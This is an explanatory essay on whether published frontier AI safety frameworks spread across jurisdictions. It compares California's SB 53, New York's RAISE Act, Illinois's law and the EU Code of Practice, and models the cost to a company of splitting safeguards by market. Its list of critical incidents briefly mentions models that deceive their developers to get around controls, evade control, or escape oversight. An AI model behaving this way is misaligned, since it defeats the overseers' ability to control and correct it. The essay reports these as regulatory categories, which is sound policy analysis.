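# Non-divisibility of published frontier AI safety frameworks across jurisdictions

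## What is a safety framework, and what does non-divisible mean?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company sets out how it assesses and manages the most severe risks from its AI models. The companies that write these frameworks are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which train the most capable general-purpose models. In the study of regulation, non-divisibility describes the position of a company that cannot meet a rule in one market only, or does not find it worthwhile to do so. A rule made for one market then also shapes what the company does in others.

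Safety frameworks and non-divisibility are connected because California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws requiring the largest developers to set out how they handle severe risks and to post part of that online, where anyone with an internet connection can read it. It is harder to say whether publication has any other effect outside those jurisdictions. That depends on what the documents contain and on what scholars have meant by a rule "spreading".

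### Frameworks and model cards

Most frameworks rest on an if-then rule, which *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* describes. The report comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A developer starts with a way a model might contribute to mass harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and identifies the abilities the model would need. Those abilities become a capability threshold. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it. Developers like this form because most of the risks have not yet appeared, and a trigger fixed in advance keeps them from building costly safeguards years too early or starting after the danger has arrived.

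Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a typical example. The threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with catastrophic effect. For models that reach this threshold, Anthropic plans protections that include classifiers (separate AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers), limits on who may bypass them, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security controls.

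Beyond thresholds and safeguards, the contents of safety frameworks vary a good deal, so a reader can't infer much from the fact that a company has published one. METR, a research organisation that helped to develop the idea, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described safeguards for released models, some form of oversight, and a process for updating the document. Nine had capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. Cohere's framework dealt with harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, rather than the mass-casualty events that most of the others addressed.

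A model card, unlike a safety framework, is published with a particular model and describes that model's uses, tests and safeguards. Developers often call long model cards system cards. The card gives the results of applying the framework's rules to the model. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It pointed to the model's system card, where it had admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Someone who read only the framework would learn that the threshold existed, but not how close the model had come to it.

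### From voluntary policy to legal duty

No law required the early frameworks. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework later that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The signatories included Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

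The pledge, archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they chose them, and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep the risk below those thresholds. It also commits them to report publicly each model's capabilities, limitations and proper uses, which is roughly what a model card contains. Sixteen companies signed originally and four more joined later, but compliance was patchy. Only ten of the original sixteen appear on METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks, and IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung Electronics are among those missing.

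Legislators then wrote safety frameworks into law. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026), New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework.

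Developers were publishing frameworks more than two years before SB 53 took effect, so a framework that a reader in Kenya can open in 2026 is not, on its own, evidence that the Californian law has reached Kenya. Evidence of the law's spread would have to include something the law changed. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines neared. The laws may have prompted these changes, but the timing alone does not show that they did. Anthropic alone published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its stated reasons included clearer definitions and new powers for its oversight body.

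### How one market's rule spreads

The older name for the phenomenon is the California effect. California has a large market and tends to set strict consumer and environmental rules. A manufacturer must meet these rules to sell there, and if one production line is cheaper than two, the manufacturer will build everything to the Californian standard, including what it sells in states that don't require it.

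In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the legal scholar Anu Bradford extended the idea to the European Union, arguing that it could set rules for much of the world economy without treaties or anyone else's consent. *Exporting Standards* (2014), a later version of her argument, lists five conditions that a jurisdiction has to meet.

It needs a large market, and what counts is how much a given firm depends on it. EU rules on recyclable car parts had little effect on American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but Japanese and Korean makers, who sold many, adapted. Size is not enough without regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish firms that ignore them, if necessary by shutting them out. The jurisdiction must also prefer strict rules, because a firm that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones as well. (Where one government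 is stricter on one point and a second government on another, a firm that cannot separate its markets may end up following a combination tougher than either law.)

The fourth condition is that the rule applies to inelastic targets, which cannot move away. Consumers in Europe stay there whatever the rules on cosmetics, but a tax on financial trades can send the trading to another city. These four conditions only let a government control what foreign firms do in its own market. For the rule to spread further, a firm's production or conduct must be non-divisible. In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford said that non-divisibility matters most to the analysis because it explains why the same company follows one rule worldwide in some matters and takes advantage of local differences in others.

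Bradford distinguishes three kinds of non-divisibility:

- **Legal.** The law itself offers no way to comply in one place only. When General Electric tried to buy Honeywell for $42 billion, American authorities cleared the deal and the European Commission prohibited it in 2001. Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the deal died everywhere.
- **Technical.** The firm cannot physically separate the regulated part. The EU's emissions trading scheme, as Bradford describes it, covers whole flights that land in Europe. Only about nine per cent of the emissions on a flight from San Francisco to London occur in EU airspace, but the airline needs permits for all of them.
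- **Economic.** The firm could separate its markets but would lose money by it. After the EU tightened its rules on chemicals, large cosmetics makers such as Revlon and L'Oréal reformulated all their products instead of running one recipe for Europe and another for everyone else.

These kinds of non-divisibility are not sharply distinct. Bradford notes that an airline could in principle land on an Atlantic island to shorten the regulated leg of a journey, and the obstacle would then be economic, because the flight would be slow and unattractive. Technical non-divisibility is not permanent either, because a costly rule gives firms a reason to invent ways of dividing what they could not divide before. Many other things are already easy to divide. Film distributors put region codes on DVDs so that they can vary release dates, prices and content by region, and an employer can pay the European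 minimum wage in Europe and a lower wage elsewhere.

Spread also comes in two forms, which people often confuse. De facto spread happens when companies follow one jurisdiction's rule in places where no law requires it. De jure spread happens when other governments adopt a similar rule. The first can lead to the second, because a firm that has already paid to meet a strict standard has reason to lobby its home government to impose the same standard on its local competitors. But Bradford stresses that de facto spread often occurs without any change in foreign law. De jure spread can also happen without any help from companies, when a government finds another's law a convenient template.

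Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over to AI. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, tentatively expected both kinds of spread for parts of the EU's AI Act, and thought that Californian AI rules might shape federal ones. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, argues that the technology is too uncertain and the Act too procedural and open-ended for it to become a world standard. He expects governments to copy selectively from one another. Both works are forecasts mainly about AI products, and the earlier one was based on a draft of the Act. They may not apply to a duty to publish a document, which is a different kind of rule.

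### Four questions about a published framework

In Bradford's cases, the thing that a company cannot divide is the conduct that the rule is about. A lipstick reformulated for Europe is the same lipstick in Ohio, and a buyer there gets the safer chemistry without having heard of the rule. A framework is a description of conduct, and the description can travel while the conduct stays at home. For that reason the claim that published frameworks are non-divisible needs breaking up:

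1. Who can read the text?
2. What conduct does the developer promise in it?
3. Which models and places does the promise cover?
4. Who can enforce it?

Non-divisibility in who can read the text does not settle the other three.

The Seoul commitments let companies withhold details from the public where disclosure would increase risk or expose sensitive commercial information. Companies are still expected to share those details with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they are headquartered. That government may therefore see more than others do, even if the public text is the same everywhere.

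A single framework can contain statements about a developer's conduct that differ greatly in strength. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says that it "will maintain or improve on" its existing protections against weapons misuse. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", and lists recommendations for the whole industry that it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Readers in California and Brazil see the same words, so a weak statement is equally weak in both places. A law that required every developer in the world to publish a framework could still result in many vague frameworks.

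The wording of a framework determines what it covers. A developer could write that a promise holds only for models it offers in the EU, or only for one of its subsidiaries, and still publish that promise for everyone to read. How much such a limit would change what the company does depends on the safeguard. If a developer protects its model weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) against theft to satisfy one jurisdiction, it protects people everywhere, because a stolen copy can do harm anywhere. Classifiers that screen users' requests are easier to split, because the developer could in principle run them for customers in one country but not in another.

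The comparison with mergers is weakest on enforcement. The European Commission could block General Electric's merger because both companies needed the European market and the Commission had the legal power to refuse. The Seoul commitments were voluntary and gave no government such a power. SB 53 does require a developer to comply with its framework, but that duty arises under Californian law. An official in another country who reads the same framework and finds that the developer has violated it can act only if that country's own law provides grounds to do so.

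## What must be published, and what goes only to a regulator?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union each divide a developer's safety paperwork into a part that is published online and a part that goes only to a government office. Readers in other countries can see only the published part, so for non-divisibility, what a law makes public matters at least as much as how strict the law is.

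As of early December 2026, only the Californian and European rules apply in full. The EU expects companies that signed its Code of Practice to have followed it since August 2025. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, gave August 2026 as the month the European Commission would begin enforcement.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but complained in a memorandum that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The legislature then rewrote it to align with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

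Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) points out that the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. The Act gives no separate start date for the report that developers must publish with each new model. That duty therefore seems to begin in January 2027, even though large developers must use the report to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois won't require until 2028.

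The division below between published and regulator-only material comes from the enacted texts: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and, for Europe, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

| Law and start date | Who is covered | Posted for everyone | Filed privately | Updates |
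|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53:** 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Framework; transparency report with each new model | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Yearly framework review; material changes online within 30 days; internal-use summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
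| **New York, RAISE Act:** 1 January 2027 | Same tests, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Framework described "in detail"; transparency report | Internal-use summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; statement of ownership and contacts | As California, but the state must agree to any other schedule for summaries; ownership statement every two years |
| **Illinois:** 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | Same tests as California | Framework; transparency report; summary and redacted copy of a yearly outside audit | Internal-use summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; statement of ownership and contacts | As New York, but ownership statement every year; audit material online within 30 days of the developer receiving it |
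| **EU, AI Act and Code of Practice:** signatories since August 2025 | Developers of models at or above 10^25 operations deployed in the EU, and others the AI Office designates | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports, so far as publication is needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk | Full framework; Model Reports; incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Framework assessment at least every 12 months; updated framework to the AI Office within five business days |

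### Which developers have to do this

The three American laws classify developers by the same two tests. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company that builds on an older model must add the old computation to the new. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

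Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. A start-up that passes the computing test but not the revenue test doesn't have to publish a framework. It still has to post a basic report with each model, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and has no revenue test. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose AI, can exempt a company from the heavier duties or impose them on the maker of a smaller model.

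It is uncertain how many more models the lower threshold catches. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI rules and proposals by the Washington research institute CSIS, used estimates from the research group Epoch AI. As of May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that three models were above 10^26 operations and around fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded from these estimates that SB 53 would cover only xAI and OpenAI. But Kodama and Chen also list Google and Anthropic among the companies governed by the Californian and European rules.

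The disagreement matters less for the law than it might seem, because a developer knows its own total and Epoch can only estimate it. But a member of the public can't always tell whether a company with no framework online has broken the law. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, and the factors it must consider include whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered.

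A company that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and sells it in Europe has to satisfy the AI Office, but none of the three states would require it to publish a framework because of that model.

### What the American laws put online

SB 53 requires a large developer to post the framework itself, not just a summary. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten topics the framework must address, including the company's capability thresholds and safeguards, how it reviews both before releasing a model, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights, and its response to incidents. The framework must also explain how the company manages risks from models its own staff use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

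The law specifies which topics a company must address but lets the company decide what to say about them. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the Assembly voted, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer could comply by choosing a very high threshold for concern about biological weapons, describing it accurately, and following it.

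New York's amended law covers the same ten topics as California's, but it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, where California's requires a description of how it "approaches" each. Illinois kept California's wording. Kodama and Chen read New York's change as a demand for a more detailed framework, which is the natural reading, though New York has yet to apply the words to an actual document.

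All three states also require frontier developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an older one. Every developer must include a few basic details: a website address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under the framework.

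A company can put all of this in a model card. Under SB 53, the duty is met if the information appears in a larger document, "including a system card or model card", and New York and Illinois copied the rule. A company that already published thorough model cards might have to change almost nothing. Illinois also requires large developers to provide the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, a small difference that could be visible in the published document.

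A developer has to publish a transparency report only if it "deploys" a model, which the statute defines as making the model available to a third party for use. Giving outsiders access mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. This leaves a large gap, because a company can train a very capable model and keep it for its own engineers without publishing a report, and the public might not learn that the model exists.

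From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires. Levi and colleagues describe Illinois as the first state to mandate one. The auditor must have no financial stake in the developer, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The audit report must address whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and reporting duties, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy.

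The audit may be the most useful of the American documents for a reader outside the United States. Frameworks and model cards are the company's own account of itself, and the audit would add, on the same public website, an outsider's judgement of whether the company followed its own rules. California's legislature considered a similar requirement and removed it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

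### Europe's fuller text goes to the AI Office

Under the European Code, the regulator gets the complete framework and the public may get a summary. A signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and must give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office should therefore have the document about a week before release. The signatory also sends the AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks and safeguards.

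The complete European framework contains information that the three states don't require. The company must justify its criteria for accepting or rejecting a risk. It must estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it already has, and give the assumptions and uncertainties behind that estimate. It must also state whether input from governments or other outsiders affects its decisions to go ahead with a model. A forecast that a company will reach the next tier of biological risk within a year, for example, would interest a health ministry in any country, but under the Code only the AI Office is certain to receive it.

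Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories have to publish summarised versions of their framework and Model Reports only if, and only to the extent that, publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. "Systemic risk" is the EU's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models.

The Code leaves room for argument about what a company must publish. A company might say that the AI Office already has the whole document, and that a public summary of its weapons safeguards would not help anyone assess the danger. Independent researchers might reply that they find faults a regulator misses, so publication is necessary for a proper assessment. The Code's recitals slightly favour the researchers, because they call for interpreting every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. But the company is the first to judge whether publication is necessary,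 and in principle it could comply with the Code while publishing nothing.

SB 53 has no such condition, so a large developer must post its framework whether or not anyone can show that posting it reduces risk. A reader in Paris who wants an American developer's framework can therefore rely more on Californian law than on European law to put it online. The AI Office may hold a fuller version, but the reader has no right under the Code to see it.

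Companies can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, and show by other adequate means that they comply with the AI Act. The Act gives developers of the most capable models four additional duties, which CSIS lists as evaluating models, assessing and mitigating risks, reporting incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity, and none of these requires publishing a framework. CSIS counts public disclosure of frameworks among the measures common to all nine texts it compared. That is broadly true, but it makes Europe's conditional requirement to publish a summary look closer to California's duty to publish a framework than it is.

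California's officials do not get the same access. SB 53 lets a developer withhold some sensitive passages and requires it to keep the unredacted version for five years, but the section on frameworks does not require the developer to file that version with the state. State officials therefore start with the same text as the public. But in New York, the new office within the Department of Financial Services that will administer the RAISE Act may write rules requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

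### What the states receive in private

The main private document in California concerns models a company uses internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from such use. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

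Legislators removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements as one of several changes to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the enacted law, a company explains online how it assesses the dangers of internal use, but reports its findings only to the state. For a model that the company never releases, a foreign government would most want those findings, and it can't get them from what the company publishes.

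New York and Illinois copied the arrangement, but their offices must agree to any schedule other than every three months. In all three states, the duty covers "any assessment" the company has made, but the section doesn't specify how many assessments to make or how thorough they should be.

Incident reports are confidential as well. The American laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

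- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe that one has happened. (CSIS lists Illinois's limit as 15 days, but the enacted statute sets it at 72 hours.) In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

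The European deadlines depend on the type of harm. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

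American state offices will summarise incidents in yearly reports to governors and legislators, using anonymised, combined information. California's reports begin in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. They might show how often things go wrong, but probably not which company's safeguards failed.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement giving their addresses, principal owners and contact people before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without the contact details. These statements are ordinary business registration and contain nothing about how safe the models are.

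Lawyers disagree about whether the three American laws amount to one regime. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them substantially harmonised and sees a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues see a growing patchwork. Each description fits a different part of the laws. The published framework must cover the same ten topics in each state, and the transparency report has the same list of contents. The filings to regulators vary more, in their deadlines, schedules and recipients, and a company can send different forms to New York and Illinois without the public seeing the difference. The main exception is Illinois's audit, where a difference between states will appear online.

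The states can also let one incident report satisfy several reporting duties. Each can designate a federal law or guidance document with requirements at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows that law or guidance then satisfies the state's incident-reporting duty. New York still requires the developer to send the state a copy.

### What counts as a severe risk

A common duty to publish a framework would have less effect if the frameworks covered different dangers. The three American states also define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

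The harm must also result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The laws exclude risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity by the federal government.

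The EU's definition doesn't set a minimum number of deaths. Kodama and Chen list four risks that every signatory must assess: the same four kinds of weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The European Commission's Code also requires companies to look for other risks by listing those that could stem from the model and analysing their nature and sources. CSIS notes that the European approach extends to societal harms such as violations of fundamental rights.

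A European framework has to address large-scale manipulation, such as a model's ability to persuade millions of people to believe a false story about an election. A Californian framework can leave it out, because persuasion is not on the state's list and a distorted election need not kill anyone or destroy property. The number of victims matters too. If a poisoner used a model's advice to kill a dozen people, the case would fall well below California's 50-person threshold, and probably wouldn't be a critical safety incident unless the developer had lost control of the model or its weights. In the EU, a single death can be enough to require a report.

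CSIS concludes that jurisdictions agree on how to govern frontier models but disagree on what to govern. The common elements are a framework, some public disclosure of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The jurisdictions differ on which businesses have duties, which models and risks are covered, and how bad an outcome has to be. This summary fits the texts well, except that it omits their differences over publication. A company could reuse most of its procedures across jurisdictions, but a document written only for SB 53 would leave out subjects that the Code requires.

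The similarities are weak evidence that any one jurisdiction exported its rules across the Atlantic. CSIS doubts that a Brussels effect explains them and points instead to people and companies that took part in several of the processes. For instance, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, and then chaired a working group on the European Code. The case for de jure spread is much stronger among the American states. New York rewrote its law to align with California's, and the Illinois statute repeats long passages of SB 53 almost word for word.

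### California's proposals of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would take California well beyond requiring disclosure. A state agency prepared them with outside experts under an executive order from September. The recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

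The biggest change would be that the state, not the companies, decides what is safe enough. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, whereas SB 53 lets a developer write its own thresholds and requires it to follow them. The proposal would also require independent safety testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. SB 53 only requires large developers to describe their use of outside assessors.

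The state could also intervene directly. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. CSIS, whose comparison ran to June 2026, had found that shutdown duties were losing support, as newer state bills omitted the one in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom's administration revived the idea five months after that comparison.

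Other parts of the package still concern disclosure, notably wider incident reporting and more transparency about companies' use of AI to automate AI research. Two laws that Newsom had recently signed already set up part of the system for outside checks. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

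If California enacts the standards or the cap, their effects elsewhere could differ from those of a published framework. Companies usually train a model before dividing their customers by country, so a safety test that forces changes during training would alter the model for customers everywhere. This would resemble the reformulated cosmetics in Bradford's account. A shutdown order would be easier to confine to California, because a developer could in principle cut off users there and keep serving the same model to everyone else.

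## Why would one document serve every market?

A developer that has posted a full framework for California could write a shorter one for everyone else. Whether it does should depend on what the second text would cost and what the company would gain from it. Siegmann and Anderljung modelled that choice for AI products, building on Bradford's idea of non-divisibility. Applied to a posted framework, their model favours a single text because a second one, though cheap to write, would gain the company almost nothing. Bradford's cosmetics makers, by contrast, kept to one lipstick recipe because a second would have been expensive.

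Even when one framework serves every market, a company can save a great deal of money by limiting some of the framework's safeguards to one country.

### When a company sells one version everywhere

A company facing a strict new rule first decides whether to stay in the market that made it. If it stays, it has to pay the fixed cost of meeting the rule, such as designing a compliant product, whatever it does in other places. That cost therefore has no bearing on the next decision, which is what to sell elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung compare the profit the company would make there from the strict version with the profit from a looser one. With the terms rearranged, one version pays if:

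> extra running costs elsewhere + sales lost elsewhere < cost of keeping a second version + fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules

Selling the strict version everywhere can increase sales. Buyers in Australia and New Zealand, for example, treat the EU's CE safety mark as a sign of quality, so a strict version might sell better there than a looser one.

Siegmann and Anderljung divide the costs into four parts, one of which is the extra cost of applying the strict rule to more customers. Software is cheap to copy, but complying with the rule may require staff. They cite a 2021 report that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, and expect such numbers to grow almost in proportion to users.

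Another part of the cost is duplicated work, which depends on how early in development the two versions have to separate. If a rule changes the data a model learns from, the company must train, test and maintain two models (early forking). Separating the versions later costs much less. For example, when European rules on driver assistance changed, Tesla cut back Autopilot there with a software update and left its cars in other countries unchanged.

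Splitting also leaves some compliance costs in place. The company has to work out where each customer is, which the authors expect to be cheap, and it still has to meet the other countries' rules. It may also have to prove its compliance again, because evidence about the strict version might not apply to the looser one.

The last part is whether a company already sells different versions in different markets. If it does, it has already paid much of the cost of splitting, and probably had a reason to. Some laws force companies to split by requiring them to keep data about a country's residents inside that country.

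### A safeguard at $2 a user

In a hypothetical case, a safeguard costs $2 a year for each user because staff have to review suspicious conversations, and the company has 100 million users outside the strict market. Extending the safeguard to them would cost $200 million a year. If the company could run a separate version without it for $50 million a year, it would save $150 million a year by splitting.

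A company with only 10 million users elsewhere would instead keep one version, because extending the safeguard to them would cost $20 million and a second version would cost $50 million. The two options cost the same at 25 million users. The kind of cost also matters. If the safeguard were expensive to build but cost only ten cents a user to run, even the larger company would pay just $10 million to extend it, and would keep one version.

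The legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter concludes in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022) that a firm saves money by following one standard everywhere only if uniformity saves more than the added compliance costs. He therefore expects smaller firms to do this more often than bigger ones, other things being equal.

Siegmann and Anderljung, by contrast, thought spread particularly likely among large American technology companies. The two views can be reconciled. A large company can better afford the fixed cost of staying in a strict market, and it has more reputation to protect. But once it has stayed, its many customers elsewhere make every per-user cost a reason to treat markets differently. This makes the most popular AI services less likely to extend expensive safeguards to countries that don't require them.

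### The same sums for a document

A developer spends nothing extra when another person reads its document, so applying the strict rule more widely adds almost no expense. Making a separate version is also easy, because someone only has to copy the file and delete some paragraphs.

A framework is as easy to split by jurisdiction as a notice telling users that they are talking to a chatbot. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that companies could confine such notices to Europe by checking a visitor's internet address and changing a line on the screen. They therefore expected the notices to spread little beyond Europe unless customers elsewhere came to value them. If ease of splitting were all that mattered, companies would also publish different frameworks for different jurisdictions.

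Customers may like a chatbot less when it announces itself, so a company may benefit from dropping the notice in Canada. But publishing a thinner framework there would hide nothing, because the rivals and journalists from whom the company most wants to keep its methods will read the fuller version. The trade publication CIO Dive, for instance, reported on the framework that OpenAI wrote for Californian and European law soon after it appeared.

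Geolocation can't keep a published framework within one jurisdiction, because one reader in California can save the file and send it on. Frankenreiter points out that websites can now tell, with some certainty, where their visitors are, and can serve them different versions. This works for a service that a customer has to keep using, but not for a document that can be copied. If the details in a framework are worth $30 million to rivals, the company loses all $30 million when it posts the framework in California, and a censored edition for Brazil recovers none of it.

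The remaining compliance costs slightly favour a single text. A second framework would still have to satisfy any other law that required one, and the three American states ask for the same ten topics. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to offer their documentation outside Europe wherever it fitted the systems sold there, since some customers would appreciate it and few would object. But if a company uses different safeguards in different countries, a single document has to describe the differences or it will mislead some readers.

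With secrecy out of the comparison, smaller costs decide the matter. A developer publishes one document if:

> cost of merging the texts + extra liability < cost of drafting a second text + cost of inconsistency

A single document needs wording that satisfies several laws at once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does this partly by defining "systemic" risk to cover both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic ones. It also includes harmful manipulation, which California doesn't require. Drafting such wording looks like modest work for a company with a legal department.

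A company that writes a second framework for another market has to draft it, then review and update both texts every time a threshold changes. Inconsistency can be a bigger problem than the extra work, because readers will compare the two public accounts of the company's safety practices, and any gap looks like a double standard. Siegmann and Anderljung recall the criticism of Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries. They think AI companies are especially exposed to such criticism because the press is eager for these stories and the companies' own staff protest. Inconsistency also creates a legal risk, since SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a contradiction between two texts could help to show that one of them is misleading.

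Suppose, again with invented figures, that merging everything into one document costs $200,000 a year, while keeping two costs $300,000 for the second draft and $200,000 for inconsistencies between them. Leaving liability aside, one document costs $200,000 and two cost $500,000, so the company publishes one. But these sums are far smaller than the $150 million it could save by using an expensive safeguard in only some markets, so a company can easily have one worldwide text and two sets of practices.

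### Which conduct is hard to split by country

The useful distinction is between conduct fixed once for each model and conduct that varies by user or place.

| Conduct | What it attaches to | Can a developer confine it to one market? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing training data or methods | The model | Only by training another model |
| Testing what the model can do | The model's weights | Hardly, if customers everywhere use the same weights |
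| Securing the weights | Every stored copy | Hardly, because a thief needs only the worst-guarded copy |
| Monitoring users and screening requests | The account or request | Yes |
| Restricting access | The user or place | Yes |
| Reporting incidents | The law that requires the report | Yes |

Testing is the clearest example of a practice that applies to a model as a whole rather than to one market. Before release, OpenAI evaluates whether a model may have reached a new risk tier, such as the tier for models that can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. If the company deploys the same weights in France and Kenya, a result obtained for the European regulator also holds in Kenya. The company would save nothing by ignoring the result there, since it has already paid for the test.

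Two things weaken the case for a single document. A developer can release a model elsewhere first and do the testing Europe requires only afterward, leaving users outside Europe with an untested model for some months. And if testing shows that a model reaches the biological risk tier, the developer might retrain it for everyone or add a filter only in some countries.

Filters and monitoring cost money with every request, so the arithmetic of the $2 safeguard applies to them too. It applies especially to harmful manipulation, because OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing beforehand. OpenAI may well be right on the technical merits, but harmful manipulation is a specifically European concern, and a developer could switch off monitoring for it outside Europe.

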